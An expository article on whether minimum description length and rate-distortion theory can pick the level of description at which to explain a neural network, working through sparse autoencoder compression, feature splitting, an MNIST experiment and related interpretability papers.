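# Description length and compression as criteria for choosing the level at which to explain a neural network

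## What is a level of description, and how can it be measured in bits?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and still not know how it does the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained networks to find a description of how they work that a person can follow. One network has many such descriptions, some long and exact, others short and rough, and they use different kinds of parts. Several researchers have proposed choosing among them by compression, which means preferring the description that takes the fewest bits for the accuracy it keeps.

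A level of description is the kind of parts someone uses to describe a network, and how fine those parts are. It is easier to discuss whether compression can select a level when the network is small enough to describe completely.

### A toy network and its parts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents colours and shapes. Each picture shows a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue. Suppose the network's task is to output "yes" for a blue square and "no" for everything else.

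The picture enters the network as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. These results form a vector called the layer's activation, which changes from picture to picture while the weights stay fixed. A neuron is one position in the activation vector, together with the weights that lead into it.

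Researchers started by studying individual neurons, which seem like the obvious parts, but as Leask and colleagues recount, a single neuron is often active for several unrelated things. This can happen in the toy network if the layer has only four neurons, because the six properties (three colours and three shapes) cannot each have their own neuron. A network that represents all six has to spread them out, so that "blue" corresponds to a pattern across the four neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations.

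A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers f₁(x), …, fₘ(x), most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from a learned list of vectors d₁, …, dₘ, the dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

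where b is a constant vector. A feature, or latent, is one entry of the dictionary along with the inputs on which it is active. Training pushes down the squared error between x and x̂ plus λ times a penalty for using many entries at once, and the researcher sets λ by hand. The usual summary of how many entries are in use is L0, their average number per input.

For the coloured shapes, a dictionary with six entries can hold one vector for each colour and one for each shape. It rebuilds the activation for a blue square by adding "blue" to "square", so L0 is 2. A dictionary with nine entries can instead hold one vector for each combination, such as "blue square", so L0 is 1. Both dictionaries rebuild the same activations. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary, although most people would probably say that the six-entry one better matches how the pictures vary.

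Two other kinds of description cover more than a single layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that suffices for a given behaviour. Here it might consist of the entries "blue" and "square" and their connections to the output, with red, green, circle and triangle left out. The highest-level description is a short algorithm, which for this network is the single line "answer yes if the shape is blue and square".

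### Kind and fineness

The word "level" covers two choices. One is the kind of description, which can be in terms of weights, neurons, features, circuits or an algorithm. The other is how fine the description is within a kind, such as whether it uses six entries or nine. In real language models the range is far wider. Leask and colleagues compare eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activations at that layer have 768 numbers. As a dictionary grows, broad features are often replaced by several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters) was replaced in a larger dictionary by three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

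The other kinds also have coarse and fine versions. An analyst can record each weight to many decimal places or to few, or can group the weights into parameter components, which are weight vectors that add up to the network's full weight vector. A circuit can keep twenty connections or two thousand. Even within one kind, the versions do not quite form a single scale from coarse to fine. "Blue square" is a piece of both "blue" and "square", so the nine-entry dictionary does not simply split each of the six entries into pieces that belong to that entry alone.

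Readers of the evidence need to distinguish kind from fineness. An experiment that finds 1,000 dictionary entries better than 100,000 is evidence about fineness, but it doesn't show whether dictionary features are the right kind of part. Comparing descriptions of different kinds also requires a common unit. L0 counts dictionary entries and circuit size counts connections, and nobody has a natural way to convert between them. Bits might serve as the common unit, because any of these descriptions can be written as a string of 0s and 1s whose length can be measured.

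A stronger hope is that a network has a privileged level, one that depends on the network itself and not on the analyst's choice of tolerance, data or code. This idea is related to, but looser than, that of a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues define as unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If the shortest description were always at the same level, that would be some reason to call the level privileged.

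### Codes, bits and entropy

A code gives every possible message its own string of binary digits, or bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) shows how giving shorter strings to more probable messages reduces the average length. In one example, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two bits per letter would always be enough, but Shannon encodes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which lowers the average to 7/4 bits per letter. Since no string is the beginning of another, the receiver can tell where each letter stops.

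Only a few messages can have short strings, though. If a message z has a string of length L(z), the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all messages cannot exceed 1, so once the sum reaches 1, shortening one message's string means lengthening another's. Grünwald uses this limit in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* to treat code lengths and probabilities as equivalent. Every probability distribution P has a matching code with lengths −log₂ P(z), up to rounding, and every code has a matching distribution. Choosing a code is therefore much like betting on which messages will be common.

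If the bet is right, the average length is as small as it can be, and Shannon calls that minimum the entropy of the source:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible messages. For a feature that is either active or not, there are two messages. Suppose that it is active on 1% of inputs. "Active" then costs log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits and "inactive" costs log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits, so the average is

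0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits per input.

Shannon works out the same figure for a telegraph line that garbles one symbol in a hundred. The average can fall below one bit per input because the sender can code many inputs together, even though no string is shorter than one digit. Over 1,000 inputs, the feature is active about ten times. Identifying one set of ten positions among all the possible sets takes about 78 bits, while recording yes or no for each input would take 1,000.

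A feature that is active half the time costs a full bit per input, so rare features are cheap. The price also depends on the bet. A code designed for a feature that is active 10% of the time, but used on one that is active 1% of the time, spends about 0.18 bits per input, more than twice the entropy. (Real dictionary entries have a strength as well as an on-off state, and the strength costs extra.)

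### The two-part code

So far the sender and receiver have agreed on the probabilities in advance. Usually they cannot, because the sender is still trying to find the regularities in the data. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have produced them, and he proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. His *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length* (1983) extended the idea so that minimizing the number of bits also determines how many parameters a model should have and how precisely to state them. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle.

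Its simplest form is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help, and the best model is the one with the smallest value of

L(model) + L(data given model).

The second term measures fit, since it equals −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the data. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with a curve through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors, which the sender must also encode. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits to state. In his example, a third-degree polynomial balances fit against the number of bits needed to state the curve.

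Suppose a sender transmits the colour and shape in each of 1,000 pictures of coloured shapes. Half are blue, a quarter red and a quarter green; half are squares, a quarter circles and a quarter triangles; and colour is independent of shape. The sender considers three models. The simplest treats all nine combinations as equally common and needs no counts. The second gives the frequency of each colour and each shape, which takes four counts, because the last colour and the last shape follow from the total. The most detailed gives a separate frequency for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight counts. Each count is between 0 and 1,000, so it takes about 10 bits to send.

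| Model | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations equally common | 0 | 3,170 | 3,170 |
| Separate frequencies for colour and for shape | 40 | 3,000 | 3,040 |
| A frequency for each combination | 80 | about 2,997 | about 3,077 |

The middling model gives the shortest message. The detailed model fits better because, by chance, the nine combinations never occur in exactly the expected proportions. But fitting those chance differences saves only about 3 bits on average, while the extra counts add 40 bits to the message. If colour and shape had been even weakly related, the detailed model could have given the shortest message, because a saving of more than 0.04 bits per picture would outweigh the extra counts.

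Now suppose the sender has only 100 pictures, in the same proportions. The totals become roughly 317, 327 and 350 bits, and the crudest model is the shortest, because with so few pictures the four counts take more bits to state than they save. If sender and receiver had agreed beforehand to state proportions only in eighths, each proportion would have nine possible values and take 3.17 bits instead of 6.66. The frequencies in the example are whole numbers of eighths, so this loses no accuracy, and the middling model comes to 313 bits and is the shortest again. The shortest model changes here only because the convention for writing down a frequency does.

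Grünwald acknowledges that the crude two-part method has a principled way to code the data given a model, but no clear rule for coding the models themselves, and that different codes lead to different preferences. Refined versions of MDL replace the two parts with a single code designed to compress the data nearly as well as the best member of a family of models. This removes much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved statistical families, but it is less obvious what the corresponding family would be when the candidates are weights, features and circuits.

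Grünwald also notes that if one of the candidate models really did generate the data, then for a wide range of model families any fixed code will lead to that model once there are enough data. This could help interpretability, where an analyst can collect more data by running the network on more inputs, but only if the true model is among the candidates. In his example of what happens otherwise, polynomials are used to describe noisy points along an exponential curve. No polynomial matches the curve exactly, and the degree that MDL selects keeps rising as points are added. Similarly, if a network's activations only roughly follow any dictionary of features, MDL could select finer descriptions just because the analyst collected more data.

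In a passage that Grünwald quotes, Rissanen rejects the assumption that some distribution generated the data and aims more modestly to "learn useful properties from the data". Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, likewise give up on estimating a "true" distribution and look for good models, which they judge by code length. So the claim that the shortest description reveals how a network is really organised goes beyond what Rissanen, the founder of MDL, claimed for his method, and it needs a separate argument.

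### Rate, distortion and tolerance

In MDL the receiver recovers the data exactly, so the sender must use extra bits to correct every error the model makes. People who explain networks rarely want exact recovery, because an activation is a list of real numbers and most of their decimal places do not matter. Shannon faced the same problem with sound and other continuous signals, which would take infinitely many bits to transmit exactly. In practice, he wrote, we are interested in "transmission to within a certain tolerance".

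This requires two quantities. The rate is the number of bits the sender uses per message. The distortion is the average error after decoding, under some chosen measure of how bad it is to receive y when the sender meant x. Shannon defined the rate of a source at a given fidelity as the lowest rate among all schemes that achieve that fidelity. This is now called the rate-distortion function, R(D), where D is the maximum average distortion allowed. As D grows, R(D) falls or stays level, and its curve need not have a conspicuous bend.

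In the picture example, let the distortion be the fraction of attributes (colour or shape) that the receiver gets wrong. If the sender transmits nothing and the receiver guesses "blue square" every time, the message uses 0 bits and the receiver gets half of the attributes wrong. Sending only the colour takes 1.5 bits per picture and leaves a quarter wrong. Sending both takes 3 bits and leaves no errors. The best option depends on how much distortion is tolerated. At a tolerance of 50% the sender can transmit nothing, at 30% the colour is enough, and at 10% the sender has to transmit both attributes.

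Colour alone takes 1.5 bits and gets a quarter of the attributes wrong, but Shannon's minimum at that distortion is about 0.88 bits. Schemes that approach this minimum code long runs of pictures together and spread the errors over both colours and shapes, so no part of the message stands for "blue". The shortest description at a given tolerance may thus have no parts that a person would recognise. Proposals for interpretability therefore restrict the search to descriptions of some approved form, such as sums of dictionary vectors, and the result is the minimum only within that form.

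Minimising a sum and minimising length at a fixed tolerance can give different answers. If the receiver must end up with everything, sending only the colour saves nothing, because the shape has to follow as a correction and the 1.5 bits come back. With a tolerance of 30% the correction is never due. The sum trades one bit of model against one bit of correction, which looks fair, but it brings in the amount of data and the precision at which the sender records them. A fixed tolerance avoids that dependence and asks the analyst for a number instead, usually written ε. (The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder is also a sum, but λ sets its rate of exchange, and neither of its terms is in bits.)

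Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the two-part sum, with the explanation as the model and the network's behaviour as the data, but then reject it. Statisticians need the sum because measurements contain noise that a model shouldn't fit, whereas interpreters have the network's complete specification and no noise. The paper's authors therefore prefer to look for the least complex explanation that is faithful within a threshold the user specifies. Their argument about noise seems right, but nothing in the network determines what the threshold should be. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, also use a tolerance when they treat a sparse autoencoder as a scheme for sending activations.

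The analyst also has to decide what counts as error. Gauderis and colleagues separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. A nine-row lookup table reproduces every answer of the blue-square network, so it is behaviourally faithful, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness if the network computes colour and shape separately and then combines them. Shannon had already noted that for speech and music, the listener's ear and brain determine how fidelity is measured. For a network, the measure depends on the person interpreting it, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that the length of an explanation, too, depends on that person's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

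The question about levels can now take a more exact form. An analyst fixes a set of candidate descriptions, a code C that gives each candidate d a length L_C(d), a body of data X, a measure of error and a tolerance ε, and then looks for

the d with the smallest L_C(d) among those whose error on X is at most ε.

The network affects this calculation only through each candidate's error, and the analyst chooses everything else. If the winning description stays at the same level while C, X, ε and the candidates vary over a reasonable range, there is a fair case that the level belongs to the network. If the level changes whenever one of these does, the minimum depends on both the network and the measurement, and the analyst chose the level when setting up the problem.

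## How is a sparse dictionary scored as a compression scheme?

Ayonrinde and colleagues carry out this search for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compare trained SAEs by the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the feature values for a set of activations, and they call the SAE that needs the fewest bits an MDL-SAE. Researchers used autoencoders and learned dictionaries as codes long before using them to interpret networks, and those older schemes count items in the description length that the newer one leaves out.

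### Autoencoders and dictionaries as codes

In 1993 Hinton and Zemel proposed training an autoencoder to shorten a message. *Deep AutoRegressive Networks* (2013) contains a brief account of the scheme. The sender first transmits a hidden representation h of the input x, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover x from h. Often several representations would do about equally well. The sender can then let the bits of some other message decide which one to use, and the receiver, who can work out what the options were, reads those bits back. The sender therefore deducts them from the price of h, hence the name "bits-back coding". Training lowers the average of

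−log₂ p(h) + log₂ q(h|x) − log₂ p(x|h)

where p(h) is the probability of h on which both sides have agreed, q(h|x) is the probability that the encoder picks h for x, and p(x|h) is the decoder's probability for x. The aim was a good statistical model of the data, and h did not have to mean anything to a person.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied MDL to dictionaries much like the ones an SAE learns. They cut greyscale images into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and approximated each patch as a sum of a few dictionary vectors. The total description length is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, the coefficients (how much of each entry to use) and the remaining error. If a patch uses k of the p entries, it takes log₂ p bits to state k and log₂ of the number of ways to choose k entries from p to identify them. Each coefficient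 used then takes one bit for its sign and more for its magnitude. Each number in the dictionary takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits when there are n patches. One version of the algorithm adds entries one at a time and stops when the total no longer falls, so the description length determines the size of the dictionary and nobody has to set a sparsity penalty by hand.

A dictionary of 250 entries encoded new photographs at 4.1 bits per pixel, down from 8. For a standard test picture of boats, the two researchers tried three search procedures, which ended with 170, 34 and 20 entries at 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel. The largest of these dictionaries has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest but saves less than 2% of the bits. Each search can get stuck before it reaches the best dictionary, so these figures may not be the shortest lengths possible at those sizes. They still suggest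 that the total length can be nearly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes, in which case missing the minimum adds very few bits.

### The five steps of the MDL-SAE method

In the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues, the analyst first fixes the error tolerance ε. The error can be the squared error of the reconstruction or the network's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The analyst then trains SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, all within the tolerance.

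The third step is to find out how precisely the sender must state the feature values, by rounding them more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance. In the fourth step the analyst counts how often each feature i takes each rounded value α, zero included, and adds up the entropies:

H = −Σᵢ Σ_α pᵢ(α) log₂ pᵢ(α)

Finally, the analyst picks the SAE with the smallest H. To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs and, when active, has one of 32 equally common strengths. Encoding whether it is active takes 0.081 bits per input, as before, and encoding its strength adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 bits, for a total of 0.131 bits per input.

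Every feature's value is rounded to the same precision. A commenter on the forum version of the paper suggested varying the precision, since for some features it may matter only whether they are on or off, while for others small differences in value may affect the network. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that using entropy already accounts for part of this, because a feature with only two values takes at most one bit to encode, however fine the rounding.

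Unlike the code for image patches, this code does not count the bits needed to send the remaining error or the dictionary. It omits the error because the error falls within the tolerance. The argument for omitting the dictionary is that the sender transmits it once but transmits feature values for every activation, so the dictionary's contribution to the bits per activation shrinks towards zero as the data grow. This argument is correct for a dictionary of fixed size.

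### Independent additivity

A short code can be useless as an explanation. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a learned codec that compresses GPT-2's intermediate activations from 12,288 bits per token (a word or a piece of one) to about 150, with no loss in next-token prediction. No SAE comes near that figure, yet the codec's output doesn't explain what GPT-2 is doing.

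Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. If z is a list of feature values made up of the separate contributions zᵢ, and e(z) is the explanation that goes with it, then

e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ).

In words, someone who understands each feature separately also understands them together. Vector explanations combine by ordinary addition, while English explanations combine more like words strung together, as with "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball". Their reason is that human memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has more than 312 million pairs, and if the meaning of one entry depended on which others were active, no one could learn the dictionary. They raise the same objection to raw neurons.

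An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because it only adds vectors. A nonlinear decoder could probably compress further, but a reader could no longer tell what one feature value contributes without looking at the others. The requirement also determines the code, because if a person is to read the features separately, the sender should encode them separately. Step four therefore adds up one entropy per feature and ignores any tendency of features to occur together.

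The paper also argues that someone who intervenes on one feature can understand the effect without considering the others. A linear decoder doesn't guarantee this, because the rest of the network, which receives the sum, is nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the claim holds. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries at one layer, removed various subsets of them from the activation and ran the rest of the network. They then tried to predict the network's behaviour by adding up one effect per entry.

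The sum missed some of the variation in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often not much. For subject-verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, it missed a median of about 2%, compared with 12% when Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE's contributions with random rotations of them within the same subspace. Adding a term for each pair of entries improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 main settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Sums did much worse in a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, where the correlation was 0.587 without pair terms and 0.779 with them. So additivity is exact for the reconstruction and a fair approximation for much of the behaviour they tested, but it can fail when someone steers several features at once.

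### Sending an activation of GPT-2

Even without knowing how often each feature is active, the sender can manage with at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per activation, where D is the size of the dictionary. Each active entry needs log₂ D bits to say which one it is and B bits for its strength. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an openly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7. Since log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.61, the result is 65 × 21.61 ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

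The paper compares both with an extreme dictionary that has a separate entry for every activation GPT-2 could produce from a text of 128 tokens, so exactly one entry is active at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257¹²⁸ such texts, and log₂ of that number is about 1,999. The paper gives the description length as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. But the formula adds B, which is 7 here, to log₂ D, so the total should be about 2,006 bits. When a reader of the forum version asked about the discrepancy, a co-author confirmed that the two terms had been multiplied and noted that 1,999 bits is still more than 1,405.

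That reply works only if the table lists every possible text, and no one would build such a table. A realistic table would list recorded activations, say a billion of them, so each entry would take log₂ 10⁹ + 7 ≈ 37 bits. By the formula, this table is a far better description than the SAE, although it explains nothing.

Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary corrects this. Suppose the sender has to transmit a billion activations and also uses 7 bits for each number in the dictionary.

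| Description | Bits per token for the values | Bits per token for the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 entries | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| Table of a billion recorded activations | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |

The table grows with the data, so its share of the description length never shrinks, and the argument for ignoring the dictionary does not apply to it. An analyst can also exclude the table by measuring the error on fresh activations, most of which it would not contain. The table then fails because its error exceeds the tolerance, not because it takes too many bits. The same authors recommend test data for small datasets. Either way, the short formula cannot rule out memorising by itself.

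The gap between 1,405 and 5,376 bits also overstates the SAE's saving. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations and the raw numbers recover practically all of it. Shannon showed that, for a given variance, a Gaussian source is the hardest to compress. At an error of 7%, it needs ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per number. An ideal code for the 768 raw numbers would therefore take at most about 1,470 bits at the SAE's level of error, so most of the apparent saving came from comparing a less accurate reconstruction with a more accurate one.

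However, 1,405 bits is an upper bound for the SAE, because the formula includes bits for the order of the 65 entries, which the receiver doesn't need. If all 25,000 entries were active equally often, the entropies in step four would total about 1,107 bits, and unequal frequencies would lower the figure further. The SAE probably compresses GPT-2's activations, but by a factor much smaller than four.

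### Splitting and merging features

Selecting dictionaries for sparsity alone rewards feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show that selecting for description length doesn't have to. Two properties, A and B, each add their own vector to the activation. One dictionary has an entry for each property and uses both entries when both properties are present. The other has three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both", and at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the three-entry dictionary always has the lower L0.

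In this example, each property is present on 10% of inputs. The table shows the bits per input when the sender codes every entry separately. The last row instead shows the entropy of the four possible states (neither, A only, B only, both).

| | A and B independent (together on 1% of inputs) | A and B together on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two entries | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Three entries | 0.954 | 0.685 |
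| Entropy of the four states | 0.938 | 0.680 |

When the properties are independent, the two-entry dictionary gives a slightly shorter code, so splitting is not justified under MDL. When they mostly occur together, three entries give a much shorter code. The switch happens once A and B coincide on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only 0.16. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that, in practice, an analyst whose SAE has room for one more entry could also use it for a wholly new direction, which would reduce the error, instead of for "both", which only shortens the code.

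As the last row shows, the preference comes entirely from coding the entries separately. Both dictionaries identify the same four states, so they would have the same description length if their entries were coded jointly. Separate coding wastes bits with two entries when A and B are correlated, and with three entries because it doesn't use the fact that only one can be active at a time. Whether splitting is preferred therefore depends on independent additivity at least as much as on compression.

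The dictionary with the shortest description is not always the intuitive one either. With separate coding, the 1,000 pictures of coloured shapes from earlier take 5.25 bits each using the dictionary of three colours and three shapes, and 4.33 bits each using the dictionary of nine combinations such as "blue square". The nine combinations are therefore better on both description length and sparsity, although colour is independent of shape in these pictures. The six-entry dictionary needs more bits because its code does not use the fact that a picture has exactly one colour and one shape. A sender who names one colour out of three and one shape out of three needs only 3 bits.

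Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a remedy of this sort for features that form a hierarchy. All birds are animals. An ordinary SAE would tend to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together, at a cost of H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B), where H(p) is the entropy of a feature that is active with probability p. A hierarchical SAE would send "animal" first and would mention "bird" only if "animal" is active, at a cost of

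H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A).

This is always shorter. If half of all inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds, it takes 1.5 bits instead of 1.62. The difference is slight for rarer features. If 10% of inputs concern animals and 5% concern birds, it takes 0.569 bits instead of 0.573.

Sparsity would favor the ordinary SAE, since an input about a bird now activates two entries. The expected L0 is p_A + p_B, or 0.15 in the last example, against 0.10 for the ordinary SAE. (The paper prints p_A plus the probability of a bird given an animal, which would be 0.60, but this overlooks that the second entry can be active only when the input is about an animal.) Ayonrinde and colleagues count such trees as independently additive because a reader can understand each tree as one unit. This loosens the requirement, since a person must now understand each tree on its own rather than each feature,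 and the analyst decides which features belong to a tree.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

The paper's one full trial of the method uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs directly on the images, so there was no other network to explain, and anyone can look at a feature and see what it depicts. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest feature values across a batch of inputs and so let the researcher set the average L0. Training usually ran for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the error on test images settled, and stopped early if an SAE began to overfit.

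The comparison used SAEs with different combinations of dictionary size and L0 but the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. Rounding the active values to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between SAEs. Description length was lowest at an intermediate L0.

With a small dictionary and a high L0, the description length grew in proportion to L0, because most of the bits encoded the strengths of the many active entries. The features were small fragments of digits, and at the extreme they resembled the diffuse patterns of principal component analysis, a classical method that does not use sparsity. With a large dictionary and a low L0, the description was also long, because identifying the active entries took many bits. Many of these features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. At the minimum description length, the features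 were longer line segments, like pen strokes, that could each belong to several digits.

Strokes are a sensible answer, and nothing in the procedure specifies them. This is the paper's best evidence that minimizing description length can find parts a person would choose, but it is limited. The researchers judged the features by looking at a sample, without separately measuring their interpretability. They also left out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which are not negligible on a dataset this small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, 1,000 dictionary entries would add about 65 bits per image. Counting these bits would move the minimum towards smaller dictionaries, by an amount the paper does not give.

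The larger gap is that Ayonrinde and colleagues used a single tolerance. A looser one might favour coarser features and a stricter one finer features, so the experiment does not show whether strokes would remain the best description at other tolerances. In the forum version, they note that, depending on the tolerance and the dataset, even a dictionary of memorised examples cannot always be ruled out. A commenter there asked whether the rate-distortion curves of different SAEs cross, so that one is better at few bits and another at many. If they do, which SAE is better depends on the tolerance. One of the paper's authors expected the curves to cross, at least with a fixed precision, but had not tested this rigorously.

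The commenter saw crossing curves as an opportunity, since a coarse SAE could supply the outline and a finer one the details. But the author's instinct, which he called possibly controversial, was to look for one SAE with a good hierarchy inside it. He suspected that people want several resolutions partly because they have come to accept undesirable splitting as unavoidable.

### Later uses

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, used description length to compare different kinds of part in DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Its dictionaries contain blocks of b vectors that switch on together, rather than single vectors, so one feature can cover a small region of activation space, such as all the orientations of a curve. The description length counts the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, the values inside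 them, the remaining error and the dictionary.

Grouping vectors into blocks saves bits when identifying which ones are active. Picking 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three vectors, an ordinary SAE with the same capacity would have to pick 30 entries out of 3,000, which takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to correct, but they require encoding more values.

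To choose a tolerance, Fel and colleagues gradually degraded the activations until performance on practical tasks began to suffer. The acceptable error depended on the task. Image classification and segmentation were hardly affected until the error passed 20% of the variance, while depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only when the error was about 10% or less. At a tolerance of 20%, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single vectors for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, with somewhat smaller blocks working best in larger dictionaries. The results at 10% were similar. This finding is more robust than the MNIST result because blocks remained the better choice when the tolerance or dictionary size changed.

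So far, researchers have applied only parts of the method to language models. *Standard SAEs might be incoherent*, a follow-up post from the MDL-SAE project, uses description length to break ties between equally sparse decompositions of the same activation. Suppose that a dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and a third vector f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. The activation f₁ + f₂ then also equals (1 + α)f₁ + f₃. Both decompositions have the same error and an L0 of 2, but they use different features and may have different verbal explanations. The post gives an approximate example from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, in which one decomposition seems to be about symbols and the other partly about expressing inability. Minimizing description length would select the decomposition with the more common feature values.

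The post illustrates this with made-up frequencies and does not measure bits for Gemma. In the Gemma example, α is only 0.01, so f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction, and the disagreement may come more from unreliable labels than from two real explanations.

Two other papers compute entropies for language models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counts features in existing SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using an entropy-based measure that gives rare features less weight. By this measure, the 21,000 features active in one component amount to 5,600 "effective" ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) builds entropy into training, which Ayonrinde and colleagues had proposed as future work because training and comparing many SAEs takes a lot of compute. The autoencoder's features are either on or off, and on Llama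 3.2-1B it compresses activations to as little as 1% of their original size with low error. Because the features are binary, a continuous property such as a colour value may have to be spread over several of them.

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) question whether a short and accurate code will be readable. They also treat an SAE as a sender, but they measure the rate by L0 and don't count the bits needed to send the dictionary. They assume that activations are sums of known concepts and ask when the best dictionary mixes them. With three concepts and room for two entries, merging concepts i and j into one entry gives a lower error than leaving i out whenever j occurs with i more often than without it. An optimal SAE should then learn mixed features, and better training will not remove them. The three-entry dictionary above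 came to need fewer bits for much the same reason. The proofs assume, among other simplifications, that concepts are orthogonal, and measuring the rate in bits could shift the exact thresholds.

Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether popular interpretability scores behave as their theory predicts, using published SAEs for Gemma. The theory predicts that SAEs that are both sparser and more accurate should tend to have less pure features. But on AutoInterp, a score in which a language model judges the explanations of features, the sparser and more accurate SAE did better in 89% of the comparable pairs of one type of SAE. They conclude that the score is unreliable. However, their theorem is about the best SAE within each budget, and a real SAE that is worse on both counts may simply be a poor one. If so, the result mildly supports compression as a criterion, because the shorter and more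 accurate dictionaries usually scored better too.

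## Is there a best dictionary size for a language model?

The shortest description of handwritten digits was in terms of pen strokes, and anyone can see that this is a sensible level of detail. There is no such check for language models, because researchers have trained dictionaries ranging from a few hundred entries to several million and found features that make sense at every size.

An early hope was that size would stop mattering once a dictionary was large enough. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" exists, and that dictionary learning would return them if the dictionary were large enough. Many true features resemble one another, so their vectors point in similar directions, and a smaller dictionary can cover a cluster of them with one entry. On this view, the true features are a privileged level,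 and smaller dictionaries summarise them.

### A measure that found the right size in synthetic data

Bricken and five colleagues had already proposed a way to detect such a level. Their short note, "Features as The Simplest Factorization", appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal results from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. They approximated a matrix of activations A by a product SD, where D is the dictionary and S holds the feature values. A larger dictionary takes more information to store but allows a sparser S, which takes less. To measure the total information, they sorted the entries of each matrix into a 100-bin histogram, treated it as a probability distribution and added up −log p over all the entries.

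They tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the true factors. They generated sparse vectors from a fixed number of factors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions and learned dictionaries of many sizes with different sparsity penalties. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the size that matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size gave the best trade-offs between error and information and matched the true factors most closely. They wrote that finding such a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to be found.

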